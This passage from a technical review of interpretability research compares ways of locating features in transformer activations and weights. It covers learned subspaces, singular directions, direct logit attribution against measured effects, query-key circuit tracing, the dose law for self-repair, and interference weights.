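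Their method looks for such subspaces in a real model's activations. It learns a rotation of the residual stream and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, so that within each block every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. With the right division, activations in a block cluster around the few values the variable can take. During training, the method merges blocks that share too much information.

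They evaluated it on GPT-2 small with five pieces of information whose location was roughly known from work on IOI and greater-than, such as the subject's name. For each one, they replaced the activations in one subspace at a time with those from a prompt where that information differed, and measured how unequally the effects were distributed. The Gini coefficient they used is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of it:

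| Subspaces from | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Learned partition | 0.71 |
| Clustered sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two arrangements | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Ordinary coordinates | 0.21 |

The learned partition's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn report its best settings as judged by these same tests, and the other methods had to use its block sizes, but its lead over principal components is large. The subspaces are coarse, starting at 32 dimensions, which is half the rank of a head's OV matrix. If features come in groups like this, a set of singular vectors might span the right subspace even when no individual vector matches a feature. Summing scores over the set would then be more meaningful than ranking the individual vectors.

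None of these three comparisons includes the singular directions of weight matrices. The studies also measure different things, so a good result in one can't be set against a good result in another:

| Study | Units compared | Outcome | Singular directions of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons, output coordinates, autoencoder features | Logit difference kept or lost on verb agreement | No |
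| *MIB* | Coordinates, principal components, autoencoder features, trained directions | Success at locating a task's variables | No |
| Huang and Hahn | Learned subspaces, autoencoder clusters, principal components, random axes | Concentration of replacement effects | No |
| *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* | Singular directions, rotated vectors | Concentration of attention scores | Query-key only |
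| Manvi and Tajreen | Tiled directions, whole-matrix directions, single columns | Share of a write's energy | Yes |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, where the same test applies to every unit. For example, Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons and the roughly 1,200 directions in the pronoun mask come from different models and tasks, and the mask also had to account for attention.

It would be easy to compare singular directions with neurons on the pronoun task. Each MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small gives 3,072 neurons and 768 singular directions, and the contributions of either set add up to the same output. One could rank each set by class contrast on half of the prompts, then set the top 10, 20 or 50 of each to their opposite-class averages on the other half and recompute the later layers. Repeating this with randomly rotated write vectors, ranked the same way, would show how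 much of any advantage comes from the singular vectors and how much from the ranking.

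## Effects that a direct logit score misses

A singular direction's direct contribution measures only what its write to the residual stream adds to the logit difference directly through the unembedding. Later layers also read the residual stream, so the same write can change where later heads attend, what they copy, and what later MLPs compute.

### How a write acts through later layers

Suppose a direction writes a vector $\delta$ to the stream at the last token. If the write is small, its total effect on the logit difference is roughly

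$$\frac{\bar\delta \cdot r}{s} + \delta \cdot q$$

The first term is the direct contribution. The vector $q$ describes how small movements of the stream in each direction change the logit difference through later heads, later MLPs and the final scale. The readout direction $r$ depends only on the two answers, but $q$ also depends on the layer and the rest of the prompt. A write orthogonal to $r$ contributes nothing directly but can still have a large total effect if it points along $q$. This may be why the learned mask gives full weight to the 31st direction of head 6.3, whose write barely changes between "he" and "she" prompts.

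A write at an earlier token has only the second term. In IOI, a head can mark the second "John" as a repeated name, but this affects the prediction only if a later head reads the mark.

### Query-key directions in the IOI circuit

Query-key directions are the clearest example, because they make no direct contribution to the logits but can still have a large effect on them. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small attends only to "Mary" and "John". Full attention to "Mary" would add 3 to the logit difference, and full attention to "John" would subtract 3. One query-key direction makes the raw attention score for "Mary" 16 higher than the score for "John", and the scores would otherwise be equal. The model divides these scores by 8 before the softmax, so the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head contributes $3 \times 0.76$, or about 2.3 logits. Without that direction, the weights would be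 equal and the head would contribute nothing.

The query-key direction's total effect is therefore 2.3 logits. A direct score assigns zero to it and all 2.3 to the head's OV directions. Both accounts are correct, but adding them would count the same 2.3 logits twice.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts. They studied heads that put more than half of their attention on one token, and split each attention score into 64 terms, one per singular direction:

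$$\text{score} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of the attending token and $x_j$ is the state of the token it attends to. They then discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, which left only the largest positive terms. Usually 20 or fewer remained, and often just two or three. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mostly on one direction. Head 8.6, which helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name, consistently used about the same six directions. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, used a wide range of directions, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

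Franco and Crovella next asked which earlier heads write along the selected directions. Wang and colleagues had already found that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 influence the name movers at the last token. With all 64 directions, many heads seemed to contribute and these four didn't stand out. With only the selected directions, head 8.6 stood out for name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also showed up for 9.9.

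To test a connection, they took the part of the earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions and subtracted it from the stream. In the local version, they changed only what one later head received, so the edit could affect the logits only through that head. Almost every removal lowered the logit difference, and adding the same part a second time raised it. The locally edited state generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, and its length typically changed by less than 1%.

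This is good evidence that groups of up to 20 query-key directions matter to the answer, but it doesn't show that each direction does. Franco and Crovella also say their rule for discarding terms may be too permissive. When they filtered the traced network down to its most frequent connections, 52% of the remaining heads were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the filtered network recovered 69% of that circuit.

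In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Crovella and two coauthors narrow the search to candidates that each consist of what a single component writes along a single query-key direction. They estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight after the softmax, so the estimate accounts for competing tokens, and remove the strongest candidates until the weight falls below a threshold. On the IOI, greater-than and pronoun tasks, most of the signals they found used one singular direction. Removing signals from IOI runs often changed the model's performance measurably, although the state's cosine similarity to the original stayed at about 0.99.

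The circuits are also much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method. For GPT-2 small, the average IOI circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154. The average pronoun circuit had 27 components and 28 connections. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small depended heavily on which name came first in the prompt, so a score averaged over both orders could combine two different mechanisms.

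Query-key tracing starts from components with a direct effect on the answer and works backwards, so it and direct scores complement each other. But it selects signals for their effect on attention, not on the logits. A signal could be essential to where a head attends and still hardly affect the answer, if the head's output has little relevance to the task.

### How closely direct scores match measured effects

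In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on ordinary text for whole layers, attention blocks and MLPs in two open-weight models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They used 64 Wikipedia sequences of 128 tokens. At one position at a time, they removed a component's output, left the earlier tokens as they were, and let the remaining layers run. They recorded the change in the predicted token's logit relative to the average logit, then checked how well several methods that need less compute predicted that change.

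The table gives the correlations, averaged over layers. The logit lens applies the final unembedding to an intermediate state. Using it to score a write amounts to direct logit attribution.

| Method | SmolLM3: layer | Attention | MLP | OLMo3: layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
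| Attribution patching | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| LexFrame, order 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Even a correlation of 0.18 means that the direct score accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the measured effect.

The other rows help explain why. The Jacobian lens, which includes the later layers' response averaged over many prompts, does hardly any better. Attribution patching uses the gradient on the actual prompt, which amounts to including the $\delta \cdot q$ term above, and its correlations are much higher. So the indirect effect is large, and it varies too much between prompts for one fixed correction per layer to capture. Halfway through OLMo3, the logit lens's direction for a token is 75 degrees away from the direction that raises that token's logit fastest. Four layers before the output, the angle is still at least 41 degrees.

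Attribution patching assumes that a write's effect is proportional to its size. This assumption works fairly well for attention writes and less well for MLP writes. Gu and colleagues' method, LexFrame, avoids it by running the state through the remaining layers with and without the write. In the order-1 version, the state attends to earlier tokens normally, but those tokens no longer exchange information with one another.

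These correlations are probably close to a worst case for direct scores. Removing a layer's whole write disturbs the model a lot, and also removes any constant part that later layers depend on. The averages also weight all layers equally, including early ones, whose writes go through the most later processing. A class contrast for late OV directions on a task with two fixed answers could match measured effects much better, but Gu and colleagues didn't test singular directions.

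In the 2023 greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues measured direct effects in two ways: they multiplied component outputs by the unembedding, and they patched each component's direct path to the logits. Both methods identified largely the same components as promoting the correct years, which confirms that the unembedding describes the direct path well. This result is compatible with that of Gu and colleagues, who compared the direct path with the total effect of a write.

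### Truth words that do not decide the answer

Unlike a token label, a direct score at least measures what a direction does on a prompt. The true-or-false experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* show how far a label can be from a direction's role. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu gave four instruction-tuned open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) factual statements, for example about cities or people, and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, and the experiments used only the pairs that the model judged correctly, 478 to 598 per model. The experiments measured the verdict margin, which is the mean logit of the correct answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's.

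They chose candidates from the weights alone, looking for directions with a word for truth or falsity at either end of their token lists. Qwen had 6,310 such neurons and singular directions, and the team tested a small sample. For each candidate, they swapped in its activation from the partner statement and measured how much of the verdict margin disappeared.

Only one or two neurons per model qualified as the "core", meaning that they reliably supported the right answer on both true and false statements and accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping the core reduced the margin by 52.7 to 56.6%, depending on the model.

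Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu overstate the core's share when they conclude that it carries more than half of the total effect. A swap adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, so swapping the entire final state would reverse the sign of the margin, a drop of 200%. The core accounts for 26 to 28% of that drop, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons.

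Many of the other candidates had no measurable effect or worked against the right answer. Twelve worked against it in Gemma, ten in Qwen and nine in Mistral. Neuron 4538 in layer 22 of Qwen has an ideal label, with forms of "false" at the top of its token list and forms of "true" at the bottom, but it worked very slightly against the right answer. Swapping it raised the margin by about 0.03 logits on both true and false statements, compared with model margins on a true and a false statement that add up to 18.8. Someone choosing by label would have preferred this neuron to one of Mistral's two core neurons, which has "shake", "shook" and "False" among its top tokens.

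The team first noticed the core neurons because their activations differed most sharply between true and false statements. This class contrast in activation was a better guide here than the token lists.

All the core units were MLP neurons. This doesn't show that neurons are better units than singular directions, because 67 of the 97 other candidates were neurons and only 14 were singular directions.

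### Self-repair and the dose law

Removing an important component often hurts a model less than the component's direct contribution suggests, because other components change their outputs and partly compensate. This is called self-repair. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads that contribute more when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes their study as the most systematic so far.

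Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that it does have one. On their account, the components that appear to step in were already responding to the removed signal, and removal merely changes what they respond to. To test this, they varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it. Let $m$ be the average of a core neuron's activations on a statement and its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's activation minus the statement's own. They set the neuron to

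$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The neuron has its normal activation at a dose $\lambda$ of 1, the neutral midpoint at 0, and the partner's activation at −1.

At each dose, they measured how much a later direction supports the verdict:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the mirrored dose, and record the later direction's activation.
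3. Put that activation into the original run. The amount by which the margin falls is the direction's contribution, $E$.

Since later layers can respond to the change in step 3, $E$ is a total effect. Between doses of −1 and 1, it followed a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core, and "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral. Each direction has one fitted slope but separate values of "own" for true and false statements. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

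Qwen's neuron 13033 in layer 27 is a strong counterweight, with an "own" value of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the normal model, −1.79 with a neutral core and −0.63 with a swapped core, where the measured value was about −0.5. The neuron's opposition weakened steadily as the core's signal did, whereas a switch would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. A researcher who only removed the signal would see the opposition weaken and might think that a repair mechanism had switched on.

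The neuron is in Qwen's last layer, so its direct score would have correctly shown it opposing the right answer. But the score can't show that much of this opposition is a response to the core. Scoring the core by its direct contribution alone would also miss that the neuron cancels part of that contribution.

Of 81 directions that could read the core's output, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero after correction for the number of tests:

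| Kind of direction | Able to read the core | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 54 | 49 | 35 | 14 |
| Attention output channels | 16 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OV singular directions | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| MLP singular directions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 |

Most of the candidates were counterweights, but this may not be typical of these models, since the team selected candidates for their truth-related tokens. The name "counterweight" can also mislead because it refers to the slope. Some counterweights support the right answer at every dose and support it more strongly as the core weakens.

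The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, but interpolating between neighbouring measurements and fitting a quadratic curve both gave better predictions. The response is therefore smooth and nearly linear. It flattens out beyond a full swap, where only ten of the 68 directions still followed their fitted lines.

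This matters for the most striking plots, in which directions go from opposing the verdict to supporting it. Of the 53 directions whose contribution crossed zero, 32 did so only when the core went beyond the partner's activation. Neuron 13033, for example, opposes the right answer less within the natural range but never supports it there.

The law may also explain why self-repair looked noisy. Each of the usual replacement values gives a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. Replacing a core neuron's activation with its average gave doses as large as 5.1, far outside the range where the law holds.

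Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that could respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Slopes were steeper in heads whose query weights better matched the core's write (a rank correlation of 0.82), while the key and value weights showed no such pattern. So the core probably affects these heads mainly by changing where they attend, a path that direct scores don't measure, though the evidence from only ten heads is weak.

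The final normalisation can't explain why a contribution changes from opposing to supporting. When the final state shrinks, normalisation multiplies every other contribution by a positive number, which enlarges it but doesn't change its sign. The team compared the change this would produce with the change they measured, for one neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Renormalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the measured change, and in half the cases it would have produced a change in the opposite direction.

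The 4.5% figure applies to swaps in three of the four models. Deletion is more likely to shrink the final state, so normalisation could still matter more in ordinary ablation experiments. The results also do not rule out components that become active only after damage. The true-or-false experiments cover one task and one answer position. Their candidates were picked by label, which excluded any component without truth-related tokens.

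### Contribution and usefulness

A counterweight lowers the margin on questions the model gets right. It may help elsewhere, for instance by keeping the model from being overconfident, or it may be a side effect that training never removed. Telling these apart requires measuring whether the counterweight improves predictions over a wide range of text.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this at Anthropic for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They scored "virtual weights" rather than singular directions, which they got by multiplying the model's matrices together. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one token, position or learned feature on another feature or on a logit, though some affect attention instead. For example, one virtual weight measures how much the current token "IN" raises the logit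 of "E".

The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million direct weights from a current token to a next-token logit. These weights can't all vary independently, because they pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Making some of them useful inevitably creates others that have no basis in the training data. Turner, Wu and Batson use the term "interference" for weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

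One clear example occurs when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" and the current token is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse, but other parts of the model push "utions" down far enough that the weight hardly matters.

They score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the output distribution, estimated by

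$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. If a weight raises a single logit by $a$, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a one-in-a-million probability scores about 0.000002, while adding 0.5 to that of a token with a 30% probability scores 0.026. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so it is negative for harmful weights.

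By effectiveness, the "utions" weight scored about a thousand times lower than the best weights from "IN", and the correct "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle of the range mixed helpful and harmful weights, so a weight could measurably affect the output without improving it.

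A direct contribution to a logit difference avoids part of this problem, because the two plausible answers are chosen in advance and a stray push towards "utions" would not count. But a direction can still separate "he" from "she" as a side effect of doing something else. It would then make a real and consistent contribution to the logits on the pronoun task, even though its function isn't to handle pronouns and it doesn't help the model on ordinary text.

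One could check this by removing the direction and measuring the loss on varied text, but that takes much more compute than a task score. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its average effect takes a lot of data. Turner, Wu and Batson used a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a sample of 1,111 weights, which was feasible because their model is tiny. For GPT-2 small, which has 18,576 writing directions, it would make sense to measure only the few that already score well on a task.
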